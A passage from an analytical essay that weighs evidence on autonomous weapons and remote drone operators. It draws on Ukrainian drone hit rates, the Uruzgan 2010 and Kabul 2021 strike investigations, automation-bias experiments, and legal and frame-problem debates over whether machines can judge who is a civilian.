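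The evidence that shared control improved scores is fairly weak. Schlafly and colleagues compared each of the four arrangements with having no robots, and the p-value for shared control was 0.031. The usual correction for four comparisons would raise this to about 0.12, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The findings on attention and regret are stronger, and they support giving robots more autonomy in gathering information so that a person can think about what to do with it. The drones in the game never made the player's decision, so the experiment can't show that a robot should make it.

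### Manual control and machine guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian manufacturers have also automated the final approach to the target. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target and flips a switch to lock on. The drone's onboard computer then tracks the target in the camera image and steers toward it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, made by The Fourth Law, which flies the last 500 meters by itself. Because the pilot can lock on from outside the range of a portable jammer, the drone can still hit the target after losing the signal. The delay in the link also stops mattering after lock-on, because the onboard computer makes the corrections.

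Published hit rates come from sources with different interests in the results. They include CSIS, an official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor in 2024, and Jajcay, who kept statistics on his own team's flights. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, contrasts the claims of drone developers with the experience of a Ukrainian unit commander.

| Source | Manual control | Machine guidance | Who supplied the figures |
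|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% | Front-line pilots for manual control; interviews with officials and manufacturers for guidance |
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | None given | A Ukrainian official |
| Jajcay | 43% of flights, or 20–30% including missions canceled before takeoff | None given | A drone pilot who had become disillusioned with the weapon |
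| Euromaidan Press | About 80% for a skilled pilot with good equipment | 80% | Developers for guidance; a unit commander for manual control |

CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits its figures for ordinary pilots, who at their best succeed about 20 percent of the time. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the same figures imply an improvement of only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Guidance therefore seems to help mainly by letting an average pilot perform like a very good one, which is valuable to an army that is short of people. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, while Jajcay says that training a highly proficient pilot by the old method can take months. CSIS counts a strike as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, even if it doesn't hit the weak point of a tank.

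The commander in the Euromaidan Press account was unimpressed by AI guidance in early 2025. His unit had tested it "a couple of times" with inconclusive results, because the target had to stand out clearly from its background. The technology has since spread. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. That increase could reflect more drones in use, better accuracy, or both.

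The same article describes a trial by the ministry in September 2026. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometers, lock onto a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. This is better evidence than a manufacturer's claim, since every company faced the same task. But a drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The ministry, which wants to buy these systems, also published no results for human pilots on the same course.

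Jajcay's log shows most clearly which failures guidance can fix. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's flights, Ukrainian jamming about 3 percent, and interference from other drones at least 3 percent. If guidance had saved all those flights, the hit rate would have been about 80 percent, the rate the developers promise. In practice it would be lower, because a jammer can cut the link before the pilot locks on. In about 10 percent of flights, the drone hit the target but the warhead didn't explode. If these categories don't overlap, all other failures, including pilots missing the target, account for only about a tenth of flights. Most of the failures came from radio interference and had little to do with the pilot's decision to attack.

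An army can also avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control to the end. Both sides now fly some drones that unwind a fiber-optic cable behind them, which no jammer can block. The cable may snag, it restricts maneuvering, and ten kilometers of it roughly doubles the cost of the drone. Despite these serious disadvantages, the drones show that vulnerability to jamming comes from the radio link rather than from human control.

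The argument from decision speed is harder to check. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that enemy systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". He sells autonomous drones, though in his current model a human still selects the target. Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes to go from a request to a strike in ideal conditions, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency. Deciding faster whether to attack would not have shortened that wait. Azhnyuk's argument is much stronger when the decision itself has to take seconds, as it does against an incoming missile or a swarm of drones.

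### Hitting a target and judging it

A drone's hit rate measures how often it reaches the chosen target, whether or not the choice was right. Suppose that in 5 of 100 attacks the pilot mistakes a civilian car for a military one. With a hit rate of 20 percent, the drones destroy one civilian car on average. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 80 percent, they destroy four, even though the pilots judge risk just as well as before.

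Deliberate attacks on civilians also count as hits. Russian FPV pilots have hit plainly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry found that it amounts to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, notes that FPV pilots see what they are about to strike and should in theory be able to spare civilians.

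Guidance can also let an attack proceed on outdated information. At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to fly the last 500 meters. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has locked on, a bus can pull up beside the target in that time and the pilot can't call off the attack. The problem grows with distance. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a drone sent 200 kilometers on its own could develop an error along the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

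Speed could improve judgment instead, if a robot that aims faster used the time it saved to check the target again. To test this, researchers would need to know how often the robot held fire and whether it was right to do so. The published accounts of SESU and the hit rates from Ukraine don't include this information.

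## Measuring how well remote operators judge risk

Teleoperators do misjudge risk, as premise 2 claims, but it is harder to say how often, or whether distance is the cause. Most of the public evidence comes from investigations of strikes that killed civilians. Investigators record who saw what and when, so their findings are good evidence of how remote judgment goes wrong. But they can't supply an error rate, because nobody investigates when a crew correctly decides that a truck is harmless.

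### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, three vehicles approached US Special Forces and Afghan troops from the north during an operation in the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. A Predator drone tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours. Its crew worked from a base in Nevada, while image analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida. The ground commander couldn't see the vehicles and relied on the crew's reports. He came to believe the vehicles held insurgents trying to outflank him, and he cleared two helicopters to attack. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12. The US Air Force (2010) pointed out that the drone itself did not fire, so the case is about how the crew assessed the danger.

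In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs that assessment almost minute by minute from the investigation's transcripts and interviews. At 5:34 a.m. the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle. Within four minutes the screeners had reported one child beside a vehicle, then two. The camera operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot passed the message on as "two possible children", although the screeners had not qualified it in their logged messages. Soon afterwards the crew saw what looked like a scuffle in the back of a truck, and the pilot reported possible use of human shields without consulting the screeners.

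From then on, the crew took almost anything as a sign of an attack. To them, cold spots on the passengers' chests in the infrared image suggested weapons hidden under clothing. The passengers stopped to pray at dawn, as observant Muslims do, and the camera operator thought this was typical of the Taliban. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew supposed they had left them in the vehicles.

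Shortly before 7 a.m. two jets flew over and the vehicles turned west. By 7:10 the screeners had concluded that the vehicles were leaving the area and were too far from the troops to outflank them. The crew replied that it was too soon to tell, and never passed the screeners' view to the ground commander. The pilot later defended the flanking theory as "the most conservative call", meaning the safest one for the American troops. This puzzled an investigator, a former brigade commander, who took a conservative call to mean not firing. The pilot and the investigator disagreed about whose risk to reduce, and clearer imagery would not have resolved that disagreement.

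According to one investigator, the vehicles had started about 5.5 kilometers from the troops and were 15 kilometers away when the helicopters struck. The ground commander thought the vehicles could have reached the troops in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer at headquarters thought 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots thought about three hours.

Distance from the battlefield can't be the whole explanation, because other people watching the same video judged it better, including the screeners, who were also in the United States. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar, looked at the feed shortly after 8 a.m., saw no sign of a hostile act or hostile intent, and advised that there were insufficient grounds for an airstrike. But the video limited what anyone could see. The screeners reported 21 men, two possible children and no women, although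 there were women on board. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they noticed brightly colored clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also blamed the command posts. The officer monitoring the operation overnight from Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks, and the more senior officers there were asleep. By morning the headquarters had decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know this when he approved the attack.

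### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport during the US evacuation. Three days later, a US strike cell, the team directing drones over the city, was trying to prevent another attack. It had received more than 60 intelligence reports in 36 hours, which repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla pulled up to a compound that the cell associated with ISIS-K and was watching with as many as six Reaper drones. General Kenneth McKenzie of U.S. Central Command (2021) described the next eight hours at a press briefing. The car picked up passengers, men loaded and unloaded bags and jugs, and its last stop was about three kilometers from the airport. At 4:53 p.m., a missile struck it in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of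 them children.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. He had collected his employer's laptop, driven colleagues to and from work, and filled containers with water for his family. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) quotes military records on how analysts interpreted what he did. They thought a package held explosives because of its "careful handling and size", and that Ahmadi's "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid surveillance. They treated a man who opened and closed the courtyard gate as part of the plot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the laptop bag looked suspicious because the airport bomber had used a computer bag.

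Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, concluded that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the mistake was to connect it with that house and that car. The threat was real, since the next day somebody fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 meters from the compound, and New York Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. Seeing one at a suspicious address was therefore weak evidence.

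Said also blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort an estimate. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance after the first stop that the car belonged to the attackers, and that 60 percent of attackers and 50 percent of ordinary drivers would load heavy containers during the day. Seeing the containers should then raise the estimate only to about 12 percent. Five independent and equally informative observations would raise it from 10 to about 22 percent. An analyst who counts each errand as confirmation will be much surer than that by the end of the day that the car belongs to the attackers.

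Officials disagreed about how much time pressure contributed. McKenzie said "this was not a rushed strike", but in the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure". JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that Said thought the time had been too short to reach sound conclusions. The team watched the car for eight hours, which is not long enough to learn a stranger's routine. It may have had more time than it used. One person told investigators that new intelligence, received before the launch, indicated the attack would not come until the following day, but the team was afraid of losing the car.

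Nobody in the strike cell noticed the children. One child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, Said found, but was easy to miss. CIA analysts working elsewhere saw children in footage from their own drone, but their warning did not arrive in time.

### Which of these errors a robot would inherit

An autonomous robot would replace the person who interprets the video and decides, but it would still depend on other people for its mission, intelligence and rules.

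| Error | Kind of error | Would a robot inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan: the crew took prayer and the absence of weapons as signs of hostility | Operator's judgment | Only if its designers or its training data shared the assumption |
| Uruzgan: the crew kept the screeners' doubts from the ground commander | Operator's reporting | No, if it reported conflicting evidence, but a direct line from the screeners would also fix this |
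| Uruzgan: the ground team connected intercepted insurgent radio traffic with the wrong vehicles | Intelligence | Yes, if people supplied that interpretation |
| Uruzgan: the plan to stop and search the vehicles never reached the commander | Command | Yes |
| Kabul: the strike cell connected a real threat with the wrong house and car | Intelligence | Yes, if people gave it the car as a suspect |
| Kabul: analysts took errands for preparations | Operators' and analysts' judgment | Only if its designers or its training data shared the assumption |
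| Kabul: the strike cell overlooked a child in the video | Observation | Perhaps not, but software that detects children could also warn a human |
| Kabul: the CIA's warning came too late | Communication | Yes |
| Kabul: fear of an imminent attack cut the investigation short | Time pressure | Partly, because faster processing doesn't supply missing facts |

The two intelligence errors most weaken the argument that a robot would have done better. In each case, people had good reason to expect an attack but linked it to the wrong vehicles. A robot told to look for a white Corolla leaving a certain compound would have found Ahmadi's car at once. It might have given more weight to how common such cars are, but only if its designers had included that factor.

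### Expectation, stress, distance and screens

Critics of remote warfare have proposed several ways the operator's situation could distort judgment. The best supported is that expectations shape what people see. Both investigations found this happening, but the evidence comes from cases that went wrong. In *Compliance Trap*, a study of the Uruzgan records, Holder (2022) cautions that a single case can't establish what happens in other operations, but suspects that the problem is wider because the investigators regarded as normal practice much of what people did to satisfy themselves that the strike met the rules.

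People on the battlefield also see what they expect. The crew of the USS Vincennes, Arkin's example of scenario fulfillment, were on board the ship and believed they were under attack. The bias therefore gives reason to doubt human judgment under threat in general, rather than remote operators in particular. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds, in machines' favor, that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer.

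The evidence that fatigue and stress impair operators' judgment is weaker. *The cubicle warrior* (Royakkers and van Est, 2010) cites reports of physical and emotional exhaustion among Predator crews and of tension in their private lives. An operator may watch a massacre without being able to stop it, or see civilians die because of a strike. One described directing attacks for 12 hours, driving home, and within 20 minutes talking to the children about homework. These accounts are good evidence that the job is hard on people, but they don't measure whether exhausted crews misidentify more targets than rested ones. A study could test this by comparing how accurately the same operators identify targets early and late in a shift.

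Royakkers and van Est put more weight on moral distance. They argue that fighting from a computer leads operators to see the enemy as less than human, which removes the guilt that would normally restrain them. They quote a young drone pilot who compared the work to a video game and admitted that it could get "a little bloodthirsty". They also cite psychological research linking moral disengagement, in which people switch off their usual moral standards, to support for military attacks on Iraq and Yugoslavia. That research concerns people's opinions about going to war, so it is weak evidence of whether a drone crew can tell a farmer from a fighter. Olsthoorn and Royakkers, in *Risks and Robots*, also argue by analogy when they appeal to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which they take to show that cruelty is harder when the victim has a face.

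The Uruzgan transcripts come closer to direct evidence. The pilot said he hoped the passengers would drown while fording a river, and the crew routinely called them "military-age males", a term McHale recommended banning because it had come to imply hostility. The crew both showed contempt for the passengers and misjudged them. But the ground team, who were within reach of the enemy, also believed the convoy was hostile, so distance may not have caused either the contempt or the misjudgment.

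The claims about stress and distance are also in tension, because killing should not haunt operators who treat it as a game. Both could be true of different people, or of one person at different times, but then nobody can infer from distance alone how a particular operator will judge risk. Because realistic images distress operators, some people have proposed showing them abstract ones, and Royakkers and van Est fear that an operator might eventually kill people while believing it was a game. Their warning is about a possible design, whereas the crews in Nevada and Qatar were watching real video. In Uruzgan the picture was poor, and in Kabul it contained a child whom nobody was looking for, so in both cases a better picture or a more careful search would have helped more than moral closeness.

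### What an operator gains from being safe

Royakkers and van Est acknowledge that distance also has an advantage. An operator whom the enemy can't hurt has no personal fear to cloud a decision, and so can hold fire when in doubt, as Arkin hopes an autonomous robot would.

The data on anger and mistreatment come from the survey Lin and colleagues cite, which the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. Of the troops surveyed in Iraq, 17 percent thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behavior. Mistreatment of civilians was more common among those who were angry or anxious, had lost a member of their unit, or had handled human remains. The troops were reporting on themselves, so the true rates of mistreatment could be higher. The survey also can't prove that anger caused the mistreatment, although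 that seems likely.

The survey's respondents were troops in the war zone who, unlike a drone crew in Nevada, were exposed to danger and death at close range. Their answers are therefore evidence for replacing frightened soldiers with robots, whether autonomous or remotely operated. Using the survey as evidence against remote operators would also require showing that anger is similarly common among them and that it leads to bad strikes.

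Safety gives a remote operator time to judge a risk, but the time helps only if people use it well. In Uruzgan the ground commander waited for hours, and McHale praised him for it, but found that the drone crew's inaccurate reports and the command posts' poor analysis had wasted the delay. In Kabul eight hours of watching made the team more confident in its mistake. The Uruzgan team was also afraid for the troops in Khod, and the Kabul team for the crowds at the airport. An autonomous robot would feel no fear, but its commanders would presumably tell it to protect those people too, and would have to decide how many cars it may attack on doubtful evidence to do so.

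No one knows whether remote crews make fewer mistakes than soldiers or pilots in combat. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2010 that, according to human rights groups, Air Force drones in Afghanistan rarely fired directly on civilians but often supplied the information that others relied on when they did. Olsthoorn and Royakkers, however, cite a claim by local authorities in Pakistan that American drones killed at least 687 civilians over about three years. Neither claim gives an error rate, because neither includes the times when crews could have attacked but held back.

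### When the human defers to the machine

Operators are becoming less likely to work alone from raw video, because software now does part of the assessment. Kahn and colleagues describe how a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to match, with 20 people, the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. With so few people for each target, much depends on whether they check the system's assessments.

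Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. People fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they act on a wrong warning. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the second kind in a simulated drone mission. In the first of its two experiments, 135 participants each completed 12 trials. In every trial, eight aerial images appeared for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to identify it from memory as showing enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

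Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, but people who thought it intelligent deferred to it more often.

The robot's advice contained no information, so participants would have done best to ignore it. If their first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as when it agreed, they must have abandoned about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones when it disagreed. They evidently had some sense of when they were wrong. But many more of their first answers were correct than wrong, so deferring to the robot made them less accurate overall.

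A similar effect in real operations would seriously weaken human approval as a safeguard. If a machine marked 100 civilian vehicles as hostile, a person judging independently might recognize 72 of them as civilian. If that person deferred to the machine as often as Holbrook's participants did, they would reverse 38 of those 72 correct judgments, and only 34 vehicles would escape attack. The number spared might be slightly higher, because participants were more reluctant to reverse when they had first seen civilians. It might also be lower, because participants made their own judgments before hearing the robot's, whereas an operator who approves targets usually sees the machine's recommendation first.

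These percentages may not hold for drone crews. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not meant to reproduce military targeting. Participants also never learned whether the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that it was useless. Professionals may also be more careful than these participants were. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work resembling their own jobs, which include all four that found no bias.

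Kahn and colleagues provide the most relevant test of people with military training. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in a target identification task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public who had done the same experiment earlier. They were also less prone to algorithm aversion, the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The cadets had studied AI, but Kahn and colleagues can't prove that this made the difference. The cadets may still make both errors, and they took the survey in a classroom, without the pressure of a real attack.

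People also report being skeptical of machines. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often doubted the robot's moral understanding, and none said they had followed it blindly. These self-reports are limited evidence, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. The study also concerned moral advice, which people may resist more than a factual statement about who is in a vehicle.

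Making the machine more accurate doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 500 correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. A more accurate machine could still make fewer mistakes overall, but the human would catch a smaller share of those that remained.

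Automation bias also complicates any comparison between a robot and a human. In Holbrook's experiment, people were right 72 percent of the time on their own, but their final answers after a disagreement with the robot were right only 54 percent of the time, because the robot gave bad advice. If researchers recorded only those final answers, a robot that was right 60 percent of the time would seem better than humans, even though it was worse than humans working alone. Good advice would have the opposite effect, making humans seem more skilled than they are on their own. Researchers who want to know how well teleoperators judge risk therefore have to record their estimates before any algorithm offers its own.

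## Choosing the features from which a machine would infer risk

Premise 3, that designers can specify the features that make a situation risky, is clearly true of some features. A robot can measure a truck's distance and speed, probably better than a person can. It can't measure the driver's intent, which is what a soldier at a checkpoint most needs to know. Whether the premise holds depends on how much of the danger a robot can observe.

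### Physical facts, classifications and inferred states

Features differ in how directly a machine can observe them.

| Kind of feature | Examples | How a robot would get it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical facts | Distance, speed, heat, structures nearby | Sensors and maps | A faulty sensor or an old map |
| Classifications | Vehicle type, uniform, visible weapon | Software trained on labeled examples | A poor view or a harmless look-alike |
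| Inferred states | Intent, civilian status, willingness to surrender | Reasoning from behavior and context | Innocent behavior that looks like preparation for an attack |

Physical facts are the easiest to specify, and engineers can check a robot's measurements against a tape measure or a stopwatch. But these facts rarely show who somebody is. In *Killing Made Easy*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey describes the BLU-108, an American munition whose warheads search for hot objects with the profile of a vehicle. He points out that it would destroy buses and cars if an air force dropped it on a civilian area.

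The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that machines are already good at classification. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 percent accuracy, about as well as people do. He also cites a commercial security product that recognized some types of weapon, such as semi-automatic rifles, with nearly 95 percent certainty. Recognizing a uniform or a rifle is therefore a realistic task for a machine. But shopping photographs are much clearer than a view of a muddy soldier half hidden by a wall, and a success rate for rifles doesn't measure how often the software mistakes a shovel for a rifle. Even a correctly identified rifle is only weak evidence that its owner is a fighter in places where many civilians own guns.

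Inferred states are the hardest to specify. Lin and colleagues imagine a robot near a suspected safe house. It combines sounds, images, ground movement and temperature readings to estimate how many people are inside, then adds aerial reconnaissance to estimate how many are combatants. The sensors could plausibly count the people, but none of these readings distinguishes a combatant from a civilian. Estimating the number of combatants would need other information, such as intelligence about who lives there.

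### Two methods that armies already use

Military staffs have long sorted risks into standard categories. The US Army's risk management doctrine uses a grid with five grades of probability, from unlikely to frequent, and four grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Each combination has an overall level of low, medium, high or extremely high. For example, a likely event of critical severity is a high risk. The greater the risk that remains after precautions, the more senior the officer who has to accept it.

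A computer could instantly look up the right cell in the grid, but only after somebody has noticed the hazard and graded its likelihood and severity. Two experienced officers may disagree about whether an ambush on a certain road is "occasional" or "likely". Grading severity can also require a value judgment. Collateral damage counts as catastrophic if it is unacceptable, so the user first has to decide what is acceptable.

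Collateral damage estimation is closer to what an armed robot would have to do. In outline, the method in US joint doctrine is a series of questions. Has the staff positively identified the target? Could the attack damage nearby civilian or protected sites? Could a different weapon or approach reduce the harm? How many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure, and is that number high enough that a more senior commander has to decide? Much of this depends on physical facts, such as how a building is constructed, and on how many people typically occupy different kinds of building at different times of day.

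The method takes the identity of the target as an input, so it would not have prevented the Kabul strike cell from mistaking an aid worker for a bomber. Estimates based on typical occupancy can also be badly wrong on a particular night, for instance if displaced families are sleeping in a school. Sharkey notes that Bugsplat, software US forces have used to choose a bomb and predict its effects, only assists a human decision.

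Under the legal test of proportionality, an attacker has to estimate the civilian harm, assess the expected military advantage, and judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to it. Heller thinks programmers could build the existing methods for estimating harm into an autonomous weapon. He accepts that military advantage is much harder to assess, because it depends on the rest of the battle. Another lawyer, Elliot Winter, has proposed comparing the lives an attack would take with the lives it would save. Heller replies that harm and advantage often aren't comparable, and uses an example from Jeroen van den Boogaard in which an attack would destroy one tank with four soldiers but also vital civilian infrastructure.

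Sharkey goes further and denies that any objective measure of proportionality exists. Heller answers that human soldiers apply the test no better. He may be right, but programmers still have no feature that measures whether harm is excessive.

### Whether a machine needs a definition of a civilian

Sharkey argues that the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot", though easy to program, works only if the computer has a precise definition of a civilian, which the laws of war don't provide. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 Protocol I defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. Even with a good definition, the robot would need sensors to identify who meets it. Sharkey thinks cameras and infrared sensors can detect that something is a human, or at least an animal, but not much else.

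The lack of a precise definition of a civilian is a less serious problem than the lack of reliable labels for training. Software learned to recognize dogs from labeled pictures, without a precise definition of a dog. People could label those pictures by sight, but a photograph of a man beside a truck doesn't show whether he is a civilian. To label it reliably, investigators would have to find out who he was, and in war they often can't.

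Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, which makes the task somewhat easier. Designers could make "civilian" the default and specify only the features that count against it. Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argue that those features depend on people's mental states. They write that a robot that cannot tell fear from anger will have great difficulty judging what someone intends, and that it can't separate threatening from harmless behavior without judging intentions.

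Heller replies that the law usually relies on outward signs. An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking. Surrender also depends on behavior. The Red Cross commentary on Protocol I lists recognized signs, such as laying down arms and raising hands, waving a white flag, or, for an aircrew, waggling the plane's wings. Most civilians who lose their protection do so by taking a direct part in hostilities, for example by firing at troops, marking targets or delivering ammunition to the front line. Under the Red Cross guidance, whether an act counts as direct participation depends on the purpose of the act itself and generally not on the person's state of mind.

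This is a good answer to the claim that a robot must read minds to obey the law, but it leaves several problems for premise 3. An act can be objective without being observable. Whether a man is delivering ammunition depends on what is in his crates rather than on his feelings, but a robot watching from above sees only the crates. The Kabul analysts had this difficulty with containers of water. A list of signs can also be incomplete. Protocol I protects a fighter who is too badly wounded to defend himself, and if he is unconscious he can't raise his hands or wave a flag.

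Assessing risk also involves predicting what someone will do, whereas Heller's legal categories mostly concern what someone is or is already doing. A driver approaching a checkpoint hasn't attacked anyone yet, and the danger depends largely on what the driver intends to do next. Intent is therefore relevant to risk even where it is legally irrelevant.

Heller concedes that intent sometimes decides the legal question too. He discusses a case from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns are recognizably toys, he argues, the problem is object recognition, which a machine may do better than a human. If they look real but the mother shouts something about playing, the machine only has to interpret her words, perhaps in a language the soldier doesn't speak. But if the guns look real and she says nothing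 clear, a human would be better at seeing that she is afraid for the children and that they are playing. Heller considers such cases uncommon. They may be much more common in a town under occupation than on a front line between uniformed armies.

### The frame problem

A robot could classify everything around it correctly and still fail to identify which facts matter. AI researchers call this the frame problem. A machine has to work out which consequences of an action are relevant without checking every one. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. An improved robot tries to deduce every consequence of pulling the wagon and is still calculating when the bomb explodes. The next version is supposed to ignore irrelevant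 consequences, but it spends all its time identifying thousands of them to ignore.

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows that the problem arises even in a very simple task. A robot in a room with several towers of soda cans has only one ethical rule: it must not knock down a tower that belongs to someone other than its operator. It correctly refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. But if the operator steers it in front of that tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the cans, because its program doesn't include the fact that driving into a tower knocks it over. A programmer can add that fact, but then has to allow for a red tower hidden behind another one, and for a neighboring tower that might fall on it.

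Briggs then considers what happens when the operator talks to the robot. A robot that believes everything it is told will destroy the red tower if the operator claims that its sensors are faulty and the tower is really green. If the programmer makes it distrust anyone who has given an unethical order, it becomes useless to an honest operator who forgot which tower was which. Even here, the robot needs to estimate what another person knows and wants, which supports Guarini and Bello's objection.

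On a battlefield the list of possibly relevant facts is far longer. The risk to civilians from hitting a fuel store may depend on the wind, whether it is market day, or whether there is a funeral procession in the next street. Designers would also need to exclude irrelevant facts, such as the dawn prayer that misled the drone crew in Uruzgan.

### Rules, learned features and current models

Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that the laws of war are hard for a machine to follow even where they are written down. Schieman notes that these laws range from very specific instructions to broad principles, and that some depend on words that are hard to define. For example, Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. What this rule demands depends almost entirely on what counts as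 reasonable, which may differ between communities.

Rules also have to be read together. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counterinsurgency campaigns, however, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Even a robot that detected the emblem perfectly could lack a way to decide how to treat an unmarked pickup full of wounded people. The emblem is a good feature for applying the Geneva rule, but the purpose of that rule, protecting the wounded, applies to the pickup as well.

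One could reply that a machine needn't follow rules if it reliably behaves as they require. Engineers could train it on examples of lawful and unlawful conduct and let it find the relevant features. Lin and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that nobody can program a robot for every eventuality, so it must learn. This fits awkwardly with their prediction, in the same study, that engineers could program in the objective features of risk.

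Schieman has some sympathy for this approach but sees two dangers. A machine that learns from examples may learn that attacking civilians is almost always wrong, when the law forbids it absolutely, and its makers may be unable to tell which rule it has learned. It may also fail on cases unlike its training data. Programmers could partly address the first danger by adding a fixed prohibition to the learned system. But the prohibition would apply only to people the system identified as civilians, so it would be misapplied whenever the system misidentified someone. Briggs makes the same point about ethical software in general, arguing that flawless reasoning from wrong inputs still produces wrong actions.

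AI has improved a great deal since Sharkey thought that machines could do little more than detect a human and Schieman described learning systems as brittle. Today's vision and language models can describe an unfamiliar scene, translate what someone in it is shouting, and explain why people might stop to pray at dawn. They could also easily predict what happens when a robot drives into a tower of cans. Nobody has to list every relevant fact in advance, because the models have learned a huge number of ordinary connections from text and images. This greatly weakens the frame problem as an objection in principle. It also makes some of Schieman's difficulties look more manageable, since a model can use context to interpret a word like "reasonable".

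Better models can't recover information that the sensors never captured. If the video doesn't show what is in a crate, a model can only guess from the context, as the analysts in Kabul did, and it may explain a wrong guess very persuasively. A model can also understand how people usually behave without knowing what this driver is about to do. And it is still hard to establish which features a large model relied on. This changes the meaning of Premise 3. Designers no longer need to write down most of the features, but without a written list they can't simply inspect the features to see whether they are any good.

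### Missions where simple features are enough

Armies could instead restrict autonomous robots to missions where a short list of features is enough. Lin and colleagues call a robot "operationally moral" if it works in such a limited setting that its designers can foresee all its options and program the right responses. Missile defense is the clearest case, because an incoming missile has nobody on board. Heller gives attacks on submarines as another example. During the Cold War, the American CAPTOR mine detected Soviet submarines by their sound and automatically fired a torpedo at any that came within range. Hardly any submarines carry civilians, so recognizing an object as a submarine is strong evidence that it is a military target.

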